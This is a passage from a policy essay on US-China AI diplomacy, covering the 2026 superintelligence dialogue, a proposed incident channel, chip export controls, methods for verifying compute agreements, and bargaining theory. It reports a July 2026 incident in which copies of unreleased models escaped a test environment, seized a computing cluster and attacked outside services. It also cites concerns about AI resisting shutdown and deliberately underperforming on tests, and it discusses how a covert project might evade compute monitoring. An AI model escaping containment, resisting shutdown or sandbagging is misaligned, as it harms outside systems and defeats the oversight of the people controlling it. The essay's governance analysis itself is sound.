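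Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts AI seventh on the Chinese list. It mentions no signed document on AI. The two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

The governments disagree more openly about where the dialogue should lead. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). On September 28 a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). China presents the bilateral talks as a contribution to global rules.

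The same disagreement came up when the presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Bessent described the most specific result of that meeting in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The second statement is narrower, because it would allow a general to order an attack in which drones choose their own targets, which the first would rule out.

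Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The above account of the agreement comes from one American official, whereas Biden and Xi themselves affirmed the narrower nuclear statement of 2024. The two governments appear to have signed nothing on AI between 2024 and November 2026.

### The incident channel

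The incident channel is the most concrete measure the two governments have announced. In remarks the Treasury released on November 11, Bessent said each side would promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its models. He gave no start date and did not explain how the alerts would work, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

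An incident in July 2026 shows why a channel might be needed. Several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. If they had attacked a bank in Shanghai instead, Chinese analysts would have seen a skilled attack coming from American computers and might have had only hours to decide how to respond. A document from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that governments could easily mistake an AI cyber incident for deliberate escalation. An early call from Washington, with technical details that helped the bank stop the attack, might have prevented retaliation.

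However, a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. To be believed, the caller would quickly need evidence from the company involved, such as records of what the models had done. That evidence might reveal how capable an unreleased model was, so the most serious incidents could be the ones a government most wanted to hide.

A call also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The governments also have not made clear what would count as an incident. Stan notes that the White House fact sheet does not define one, and Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other.

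### Whether small steps lead anywhere

Supporters of small steps can point to the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. Their first agreements to limit strategic weapons followed in 1972. The hotline may have contributed little to those treaties, since the fear left by the crisis could explain all of them. But leaders of the two countries used it during the 1967 Middle East war to avoid misunderstanding the movements of each other's fleets.

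Regular contact could also reduce suspicion around AI safety. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, Trump dismissed fears of extinction from AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared it was losing the race. Test results are harder to dismiss as a trick, especially if each side can reproduce the other's. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's.

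The Center for American Progress argues that serious talks require only an understanding of the danger, not trust. The Communist Party wants to stay in power, and an AI that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. Chinese leaders probably think they can manage their own companies, so they may worry more about an American company that rushes out a dangerous model. If so, they have a selfish reason to find out what Washington is doing about it.

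This is a good argument for talking, but diplomacy may be too slow for the technology. IFP cites measurements suggesting that the length of software task an AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, the tasks would have grown sixteen times longer in the 28 months between the Geneva talks and the next official dialogue, in September 2026. IFP also reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028, while a simple model from the research group METR projects that AI will do more than 99% of it by 2032. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union took almost nine years to get from a hotline to limits on strategic weapons.

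A supporter of small steps could reply that a grand negotiation would be even slower, and that neither government is offering one. That reply is fair if the small steps help the governments reach a larger agreement sooner. IFP's preparations for verification might do so, because some of the technical work would be ready if the governments later wanted a deal. Exchanging advice on red teams would make individual models safer but do much less to prepare for a settlement.

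These steps could also be mistaken for progress while the race continues. The Soviet nuclear stockpile more than doubled between the hotline and the 1972 agreements. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The day after the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. A president can now point to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that doesn't commit anyone to slowing development. Officials could easily use the talks to reduce pressure for stronger measures, though nobody has shown that the talks have had this effect.

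The Center for American Progress named five results it wanted from the September meetings. They make a demanding but useful test of how much the governments achieved:

| What the Center wanted | What the governments announced in September |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | Agreement to set up an incident channel |
| A definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down | No published definition |
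| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A general dialogue, with the next exchange due by or in November |
| A joint declaration that research on alignment and control should be public | Nothing in the Chinese list |
| A joint presidential statement on loss of control | Separate lists, with no mention of loss of control in the Chinese one |

The governments agreed to the red phone and to part of the third request, but to nothing that would help them decide when to slow down. That question connects these small steps to a settlement, though one round of talks could hardly have resolved it.

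### Chips for safety

Some people would speed up the process with a "chips for safety" trade, in which the United States would ease its export controls on AI chips and China would promise stronger safety measures. The trade is appealing because Washington controls something that Beijing has asked for. Chinese officials complain that the controls are meant to hold back their country's development. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published what many observers took to be China's conditions. It asked the United States to distinguish real security threats from technological competition, and to prove that any rules would also bind American companies.

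The Center for American Progress thinks the United States already meets most of the second condition. In June the government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew them from public use. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. But the administration has kept its system for approving new models secret, so China can hardly treat it as proof.

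Singer says Washington should reject trading chips for safety, as it did in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander also oppose the trade, and they don't want American officials to use the safety talks to make China give up its open-weight models. McGuire wants tighter export controls but thinks they need not prevent cooperation on safety. Events in November partly support him, since the Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new chip restrictions. But the meeting produced very little that required a concession from either side.

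IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China and a lead of about eight months, which is longer than the three months Raschka measured for open-weight models. Tighter chip controls could increase the compute advantage to more than a hundredfold. If the United States also stopped Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models, IFP thinks the lead could exceed two years in the best case. It argues that a longer lead would give American companies more time for safety work and American diplomats more leverage.

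That leverage is of little use as an inducement if Washington has ruled out ever relaxing the controls. Washington could still threaten to tighten them further, but the threat weakens as China learns to make its own chips. China may already want some American chips less than participants in the debate assume. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were placing few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can buy under licence, though he has an interest in playing down the demand, and the companies might be keener on a better chip. The United States is already selling the H200, apparently without asking for any safety commitment in return.

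The best argument against the trade is that China could break its commitments more easily than the United States could recover the chips. Once the hardware was in China, Chinese companies could use it for years, even if their government dropped its commitments the following month. Offering rented computing power would be safer. According to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips rented in Thailand. Washington could allow such rentals only while China kept its commitments, although China would keep any model it had already trained. In November, however, the Commerce Department moved to restrict these rentals too. Even with rented chips, American officials would need a way to check whether China was keeping its commitments.

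## What each side could verify

If the United States rented chips to China on conditions, American officials would have to know where the chips were and what Chinese companies were doing with them. A settlement on superintelligence would also require checking whether either government was hiding a project and whether researchers were learning to get more out of fewer chips. Inspectors could start counting chips as soon as governments let them in. Engineers have designed systems to check what a data centre computes without exposing its secrets, but none has been proven. Finding a hidden project would depend mostly on spies and informers, and progress in algorithms would be the hardest to monitor.

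### Where the chips are

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, so a secret project might have no site large enough to stand out. Chips are easier to follow because TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

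In the low-tech method, each government declares its data centres and the number of chips in each. Inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They compare the totals with the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Other inspectors track new chips as they leave the factories. Satellite images provide an independent check on how data centres are growing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, though they can't show how many chips are inside.

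A high-tech method would check a chip's location remotely. Servers in known places would send the chip a signal and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted that key could move the chip elsewhere and leave a cheap device in the data centre to reply in its place. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect this method to need chips that resist tampering better than today's.

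Both methods are weakest on chips that companies sold before tracking began. Smuggled chips may not appear in anyone's records, and for chips made in China, American officials would depend on Chinese companies' records. But there may be few chips this hard to trace. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare.

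### What a declared data centre is doing

American officials could know that a building in Guizhou holds 10,000 H100s without knowing what the chips are computing. One approach is to account for the chips' time. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips have 7.2 million chip-hours. Suppose the operator logs only 7 million of them. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the operator could perform about 3 × 10²³ operations in the 200,000 unlogged hours. After four such months, the operator could have secretly trained a model above the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

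The log could also be false, so inspectors would rerun a sample of the jobs to see whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart admit this requires computers that both governments trust, which they call "a tall order". The United States might use a machine it supplied to steal Chinese secrets, and China might use one of its own to fake the results.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, tries to do without a machine that both sides trust:

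1. Inspectors attach network taps, which are simple recording devices, to the data centre's cables. The taps convert the traffic into hashes, short codes that would change if anyone altered the data but that do not reveal the data.
2. The inspecting government receives the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, inspectors pick some of the hashes at random. The operator must feed the matching data into isolated computers inside the data centre.
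4. These computers check the data against the hashes, rerun the job and release only an answer whose form both sides have agreed in advance, such as whether the job used a permitted model.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) develop the first step for every cable that connects a cluster to the outside world.

Random checks work well against a government that wants to avoid getting caught. If inspectors check one job in a thousand, a government that runs 1,000 forbidden jobs has a 37% chance of escaping detection. At 5,000 jobs, the chance is less than 1%, and training a large model takes many more steps than that.

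Inspectors could also limit how much data the cables carry. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting chips exchange data quickly within groups of, say, 128, but only slowly with everything outside the group. Answering customers in text needs little capacity, but chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to it. Sending a full update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take 28 hours at ten megabytes a second. This method needs only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to code. But researchers are finding ways to train with fewer and smaller exchanges, and a data centre that serves video needs much more capacity than one that serves text.

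In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research. Baker, Kulp and colleagues concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that governments could probably get around technical monitoring until engineers made substantial progress. In July 2026 Alexander wrote in *Introducing Plan A* that the technology for Plan A could be ready in one to two years. Kokotajlo expects the first devices to cost several billion dollars in total, and monitoring to add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

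Early tests suggest that one or two years may be optimistic. The engineering company Amodo Design tried to wipe the memory of a rack of AI hardware and prove that it had done so. Regular wipes would stop an operator from gradually building a forbidden model on the hardware. The first attempt took about a day and apparently left more than 100 terabytes unwiped.

Rerunning jobs exactly is also hard. A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the LessWrong version of Cankaya's paper, points out that every layer of software would have to produce identical results each time, and that any update could break this. DeepSeek and another AI company, Thinking Machines, already use software that gives repeatable results, and they report little loss of speed. But nobody has shown that they can keep it working across every data centre in two countries.

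Officials would have to interpret even a complete record. A hash might fail to match because the operator cheated or because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory. Cankaya warns that a cheating operator could blame a malfunction, and that treating every malfunction as cheating would quickly destroy the agreement. The proposed remedy is a series of investigations, each disclosing more than the last, ending in a finding of error or malice.

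Even when monitoring works, people can make the wrong decision. No procedure can force a regulator to report a finding that embarrasses the president, or stop a leader who wants the deal to survive from explaining away an alarm. The AI Futures Project's own account of how Plan A might fail includes regulators who defer too much to companies and officials who underestimate the risks of systems they approve.

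### Whether anyone is hiding a project

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to detect a violation. Three are technical: security features inside chips, taps on cables, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. But inspectors can't put taps or sensors in a building they don't know about. With only the three methods that rely on people, the chance of missing a violation rises to 12.5%. The real figure could be much higher, because a government that frightens its engineers into silence would defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews at once.

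Governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews now, without new technology. A secret project needs engineers, electricians and guards, and any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. Better lie detectors might help, though governments could abuse them. The Institute for Progress recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute without China's cooperation. These would be useful even if China later expelled inspectors.

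A large project is easier to find, but its owner can split it across many sites. Half a million H100s draw about 350 megawatts for the chips alone, which would be conspicuous in one place. Spread over 100 sites of 5,000 chips each, they would draw 3.5 megawatts per site, about as much as a factory might use. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites of about this size could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

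### What the missing chips could do

The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and governments could trace most of the rest through sales records. *Introducing Plan A* describes the remaining 1.5% sometimes as a share of the world's chips and sometimes as a share of China's, a difference that matters a great deal.

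A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a more precise estimate from the group's research. Assuming that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out its side competently, the group gives an 80% chance that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the *world's* AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence. Its median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection.

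In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. If China had a tenth of them, roughly its recent share, 1.5% of its chips would be 300,000, while 1.5% of the world's would be 3 million. The 98.5% figure therefore makes most sense as a cautious estimate for the whole world. China would have to conceal about one in thirteen of its own chips to hide 1.5 million.

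Even the smaller amounts of compute are large by 2025 standards. The covert project in *AI 2040* has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, enough to repeat the largest training run of 2025 in about a month. In the scenario, superintelligence would be expected in 2031 if there were no deal, only a year after the date the pause begins. One reader therefore asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to do one year's work.

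The reply, apparently from one of the scenario's authors, is that progress depends heavily on compute. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would have been doing AI research, so a project with 500,000 would have one two-hundredth as many. If progress were proportional to compute, a year's work would take it 200 years. But extra chips bring diminishing returns. Davidson's rule, based on the AI Futures Project's estimates, is that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster. By that rule, *N* hidden chips would need about (100 million ÷ *N*)^0.7 years to do the remaining year's work. This is a rough check, much simpler than the AI Futures Project's own model:

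| Hidden H100-equivalents | What the number represents | Time with the algorithms of 2030 | Time if algorithms become ten times more efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 1.5% of China's chips | 58 years | 12 years |
| 500,000 | The covert project in *AI 2040* | 41 years | 8 years |
| 1.5 million | The median estimate | 19 years | 4 years |
| 3 million | 1.5% of the world's chips | 12 years | 2 years |

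The worst case of 12 years fits Alexander's statement that a covert project would take "somewhere north of a decade". Hidden chips also wear out. Another commenter thinks most fail after about five years of use, and a covert project would struggle to replace them if inspectors controlled the factories.

The last column shows how much the result depends on algorithms. A tenfold gain in efficiency has the same effect as ten times as many chips, so it cuts each breakout time to a fifth. A gain that size would take just over two years at the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, or about seven months at MIRI's estimate of 60-fold a year.

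Plan A would deliberately slow this progress, but it would have to slow it a lot. A project with 500,000 chips would need ten years only if the algorithms available to it improved by no more than about 40% a year. With 1.5 million chips, the limit falls to about 18%. The author who replied said that how much progress would leak to a covert project is an open question. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the group had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

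### Whether algorithms are improving

Inspectors would have few ways to check the assumption that matters most. Baker and colleagues designed their verification methods for projects that use thousands of chips for months, but a researcher can try out many ideas on far fewer. Inspectors could measure progress indirectly by testing permitted models. If this year's model matched last year's with a third as many training operations, training methods must have improved. But this works only for models that companies declare, and only after somebody has found the improvement. To learn about secret research, inspectors would again depend on interviews, whistleblowers and spies.

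Plan A's rule that companies must publish their methods would make open research easier to follow, but a commenter on *AI 2040* imagines how regulators might still lose track of it. In this scenario, an Indian company publishes a paper about training data that makes its AI smoother to use. Academics notice that the model also seems smarter, though standard tests don't show it, and they suspect that the paper leaves out important details. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. Before it makes any progress with its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the technique.

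The commenter doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. If algorithms would otherwise improve threefold each year, halving that pace would still leave gains of about 73% a year, well above the 40% limit. Another commenter reports that one of the scenario's authors conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown must come from regulators, because transparency alone would not discourage enough research. If the first commenter is right about regulators, a covert project could be ready in well under a decade.

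### How much an inspector may see

Foreign inspectors could detect more cheating if they were allowed to see everything, but few governments would agree to that. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspection must reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. If no form of inspection meets both conditions, rivals will keep arming even when a deal would leave both better off. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where a search thorough enough to rule out hidden weapons could also have shown the United States where to strike.

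Nuclear inspectors have partly solved the problem of checking weapons without revealing their design. Under New START, American inspectors could count the warheads on a Russian missile while covers hid the warheads' design. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, concludes that, with certain preparations, checking AI development on thousands of specialised chips would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed.

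Cankaya's hashes would conceal data as the covers concealed warheads. American officials could confirm that a Chinese data centre had run only permitted models without seeing the models, the training methods or any customer's questions. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information, and a dishonest inspector might try to send data out through a tap. Cankaya proposes giving the operator a copy of everything the tap sends, so that the operator can spot anything extra.

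Confidential inspection protects finished models much better than ideas, because even a small leak could reveal an idea. Through a leak of one kilobit a second, copying a trillion-byte model would take about 250 years, but copying a 100-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 13 minutes.

Nvidia's chips can also protect secrets during inspection by creating sealed areas, called trusted execution environments, that run only code both governments have approved. Scher and Thiergart suggest testing a rival's model this way without seeing its weights, but they doubt that existing chips could withstand attack by a determined state. China would also have to trust an American company's hardware. Cankaya's system avoids this by having each government use its own devices and check the other's results.

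Checking compliance with some rules would expose a lot of sensitive information even if the technology worked perfectly. To prove that its army was not using a permitted model for forbidden cyberattacks, China would have to let a machine classify the army's requests to the model and report the result to Washington. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Generals would have to reveal less under a deal that limited training but did not restrict military use.

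Hashes also can't hide where a data centre is. A register of every large data centre is a list of targets, and most of the proposals that rely on force would give it to the government most likely to attack. The remote method would expose less, because it might reveal only a chip's general location, but inspectors couldn't see what else was in the building. If engineers can make confidential inspection work, it could probably protect most of what is on the chips by Coe and Vaynman's standard, but not the chips themselves. A government would have to accept that vulnerability, as MAIM and Plan A propose, or refuse the inspections.

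### How much verification each proposal needs

This ranking runs from the least demanding proposal to the most demanding, according to how much each government would need to know about the other for the arrangement to work:

| Proposal | What the governments would have to verify |
|---|---|
| 1. Small practical agreements | Very little, since each side can try out the other's testing methods, though incident reports need some evidence |
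| 2. Negotiation from a decisive lead | Little while the lead grows, then whether China keeps the terms |
| 3. Deterrence through sabotage | Whether a rival has begun an intelligence recursion, at first through each side's own spies |
| 4. A joint project | Who controls the project and, if members ban outside work, whether anyone is training large models elsewhere |
| 5. Plan A | The location of nearly all chips, what every large data centre is doing, and how fast algorithms are improving |
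| 6. A halt | Everything in Plan A, down to groups of 16 chips under MIRI's draft, as well as banned research |
| 7. The treaties in *AI 2027* | The location of most chips, and the goals of the AI that enforces the treaty |

A halt needs more verification than Plan A partly because a hidden project gains more ground when its rivals have stopped. Discussing *AI 2040*, a commenter proposes a halt in which governments also destroy many of the existing chips and dismantle the factories that make them. One of the scenario's authors replies that 100,000 hidden chips could matter even then, though they would bring little advantage under Plan A. After ten years of secret work on algorithms, the project might be only a few years from automating AI research. The commenter answers that a state that had destroyed its own chipmaking machines would be unlikely to risk a secret project, and that spies would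 probably find one. This argument is weaker for MIRI's draft, which leaves the chips and the factories in place.

The treaties in *AI 2027* come last because they depend on the goals of the AI that enforces them. Secure hardware could prove that inspectors were testing the same model that a government was using. But Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing models is still young, and that many of a model's important properties may remain impossible to verify even with secure hardware.

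## Why each side would sign, and when

The American and Chinese governments would each compare a settlement with what they expected to get by racing, and those expectations could change several times before anyone built superintelligence. Perfect inspections would show each government whether the other was complying, but would not make the agreement worth signing.

### What racing is worth

An invented example shows what a deal has to offer. Suppose the wealth, security and influence that superintelligence would bring total 100%. A race carries a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves both countries with nothing. If there is no disaster, the United States has a 70% chance of winning everything and China has a 30% chance. On average, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% to the United States and 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% to China.

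Those figures add up to only 80%, because disasters destroy a fifth of the value. If a deal prevents disaster, the governments can divide the missing 20%. Any split that gives the United States between 56% and 76% leaves both better off than racing.

This reasoning comes from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when fighting destroys things they could have shared. In his example, two players divide $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each, so both should prefer any peaceful split from $31–$69 to $69–$31. Fearon shows that such splits exist under broad conditions, so an explanation of war has to show why states fail to agree on one.

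Governments could share superintelligence even if only one of them can build it first. They could divide the profits, the chips or the votes in a joint project, or even draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to share out construction contracts. But whoever lost the draw would have to stand by while the winner built the most powerful technology in history. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over seemingly indivisible stakes are really commitment problems, and that argument fits this case well.

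Verification matters because each government might do best by racing while the other holds back. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use illustrative scores to show how supporters of racing see the choice. Each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. On these scores, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If both could verify perfectly what the other was doing and respond fast enough to matter, neither could race alone, and the choice would be between 3 points each for holding back and 2 each for racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the scores are wrong, because racing is more dangerous than its supporters assume and winning may bring less control over others than they expect.

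### When both expect to win

The deal in the example becomes impossible if both governments are too confident. If the United States believes it would win 90% of the time, it values racing at 72%. If China puts its own chance at 40%, it values racing at 32%. Their demands add up to 104%, so no split can satisfy both.

A deal can survive more overconfidence when both sides see a higher risk of disaster. At a 20% risk, a deal is possible if the two governments' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to less than 125%. At a 5% risk, the limit is about 105%. In the example the estimates total 130%, but if both governments raised their estimate of the risk from 20% to 25%, their combined demands would fall to 97.5% and a deal would be possible again. Evidence that the race is dangerous could therefore help as much as evidence about who is ahead.

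Fearon explains why governments often can't settle a disagreement like this by comparing what they know. Leaders have private information about their own strength and reason to exaggerate it to get better terms. American officials could show Beijing an unreleased model to prove that China was losing, but that would give away secrets that helped them lead. Chinese officials might also suspect that the demonstration was staged. Fearon knows of no clear case in which a rival's tough bargaining convinced leaders that they were less likely to win a war.

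Chinese leaders may not think they are losing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* says the United States leads by perhaps eight months in AI models, but that China leads in many other things, including batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and older types of chip. According to the essay, a few years would be unlikely to persuade such a confident country that it needed one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid its downfall. A co-author of *AI 2040* conceded that the case for China signing would be much weaker if China caught up, or didn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But the United States would then have more reason to sign.

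The bargaining example supports the co-author's view. If each country had an even chance of winning, racing would be worth 40% to each, and both would prefer any split that gave the United States between 40% and 60%. A change in the odds would shift the range of possible deals but not eliminate it, as long as both governments noticed the change. A deal could fail if Beijing sees China catching up while Washington still sees a comfortable lead.

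### Promises that the stronger side would outgrow

Two governments that agree about the odds can still fail to make a deal. A side that expects to grow stronger cannot easily make a credible promise not to reopen the bargain later, which Fearon calls a commitment problem.

In the example, the governments might settle on 66% for the United States and 34% for China. But suppose both foresee that within a year the United States would have a 90% chance of winning a race. Racing would then be worth 72% to the United States and only 8% to China, so Washington could demand new terms that left China with little more than 8%. One year at 34% and nine at 8% would give China an average of 10.6%, less than half of the 24% it expects from racing immediately. Even if China received everything in the first year, its average would be only 17.2%, so it races, although both governments would have preferred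 a permanent 66–34 split.

The speed of the change prevents a deal. If the American position took five years to improve by the same amount, an opening share of just over 40% would be enough for China. A fast intelligence recursion would leave no time for this compensation.

Fearon stresses that the declining state acts because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it does not expect an attack. This can happen without either side lying or being unusually greedy. His example is 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid a German attack, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, though it did not cause the war by itself.

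A concession can also change the balance of power that made it acceptable. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands that he apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. The Soviet Union then invaded. Conceding chips or algorithms carries a similar risk. Forethought worries that Plan A would leave China better placed to win a later race, and an American negotiator would have to consider what China might demand next.

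The rising side can sometimes solve this commitment problem by limiting its own gains. European powers once practised "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make matching gains so that they had less reason to attack. Plan A is similar in that the two governments raise the ceiling on AI capabilities together. But AI creates a second commitment problem, which Fearon illustrates with two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than fight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. States usually cooperate because they will deal with each other again, and a country that cheats on a trade agreement can expect retaliation. A dead gunslinger cannot retaliate, and a country whose rival has gained a decisive strategic advantage may not be able to either.

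### The price in Washington and Beijing

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A treats a shared interest as if it were a bargain both sides have reason to accept. To attract China, Plan A would offer access to algorithms, time for Chinese companies to catch up, and a place near the frontier. Friedman thinks these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. But a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment.

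Alexander, speaking only for himself in *Introducing Plan A*, reports that the AI Futures Project considers Chinese agreement plausible because China is losing and "an enforced tie would be in their favor". In the example, an equal split would give China 50% instead of 24%, but it would give the United States 50% instead of 56%, so Washington should refuse. With a 70% chance of winning, the United States should accept a tie only if it estimates the risk of disaster at more than about 29%.

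Kokotajlo's own estimate is well above that. He told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that he thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. If the risk is above 50%, even a country certain to win should prefer a tie. An American official who puts the risk at 5% would value racing at 66.5% and see a tie as a large concession to China. Friedman and the group therefore disagree partly about how dangerous the technology is, and changing the terms of a treaty won't settle that disagreement.

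Kokotajlo gives Americans a second reason to want a deal. Superintelligence would be useful in domestic power struggles, so a president might use it to become dictator of the United States, which would be hard to do with nuclear weapons. If an American victory had a one-in-four chance of ending in dictatorship, and ordinary Americans then got nothing, racing would be worth 42% to them instead of 56%, and they should accept a tie. A president who expected to become the dictator might still prefer to race.

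Friedman's dilemma also leaves out deals that fall between a tie and a decisive advantage, such as a 66–34 split, which would suit both countries in the example. Plan A is not quite a tie either, since the United States would keep more compute than China.

Friedman's points about domestic politics are harder to answer. He says Plan A in effect gives the United States China's ability to command industry and China the American openness to audits. The US government does not own the laboratories or data centres, Congress controls the money, courts would hear the companies' claims, and a formal treaty needs two thirds of the Senate. If enough senators insisted on an American share of at least 80%, they could block every deal China would accept, even though the United States would be better off with one. China's leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer a weaker AI industry under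 their own control to a stronger one open to foreign inspectors.

Other countries would want a share of the benefits too. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all have leverage over the chip supply, and Friedman expects them to bargain for technology, exemptions or security guarantees. If they took 15% of the value in the example, only 5% would be left to make a deal more attractive to both superpowers than racing.

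### What officials and scholars in China have said

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese statements to show that China is willing to cooperate. The selection is therefore one-sided, but some of the statements are striking. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

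In September 2026 TC260, the committee that writes China's main AI and cybersecurity standards, described a "self-accelerating trend" in AI, including recursive self-improvement. It asked whether the technology might develop faster than people could anticipate or control. It also discussed reports of AI systems resisting shutdown or deliberately doing badly on tests. This concern is close to the red line Hendrycks proposes, although the committee did not suggest a ban.

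Some Chinese scientists go much further. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction, and he has signed a letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. In April 2026 he said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. He also co-led a report for the World Internet Conference, which China's main AI regulator organises. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the report discusses risks to "even human survival" and loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence. China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a finding by the research group Concordia AI cited in a Jewish World Review column.

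These statements suggest that influential people in China take the danger seriously, which makes a deal more likely, but they are far from an offer. The officials call for a global framework, usually under the United Nations, but do not say at what capability China would stop or what it would want in return. A 2026 paper from Tsinghua CISS proposes to "decouple the governance of risks from the competition over capabilities". That could work for incident reports, but the capability that would win a competition over superintelligence is the same one that might escape control.

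According to an article in China-US Focus, China is cautious because formal cooperation on sensitive technology amid deep distrust often seems to carry more risk than benefit. The article recommends limited cooperation to reach a shared understanding of the risks.

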